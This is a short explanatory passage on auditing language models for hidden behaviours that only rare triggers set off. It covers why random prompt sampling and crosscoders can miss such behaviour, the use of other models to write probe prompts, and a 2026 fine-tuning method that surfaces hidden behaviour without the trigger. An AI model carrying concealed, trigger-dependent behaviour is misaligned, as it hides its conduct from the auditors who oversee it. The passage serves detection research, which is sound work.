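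Adding more prompts is a slow way to find a behaviour with a rare trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including such a prompt. Examining a model's internal features may reveal an assumption that never appears in its output, but a crosscoder also learns from a sample of text and can miss a feature that rarely activates in that sample.

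Auditors can instead search for inputs that reveal hidden behaviour. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes avoiding much of this search by fine-tuning a limited number of the model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviour without using the trigger or training on examples that closely resembled the behaviour. The researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.
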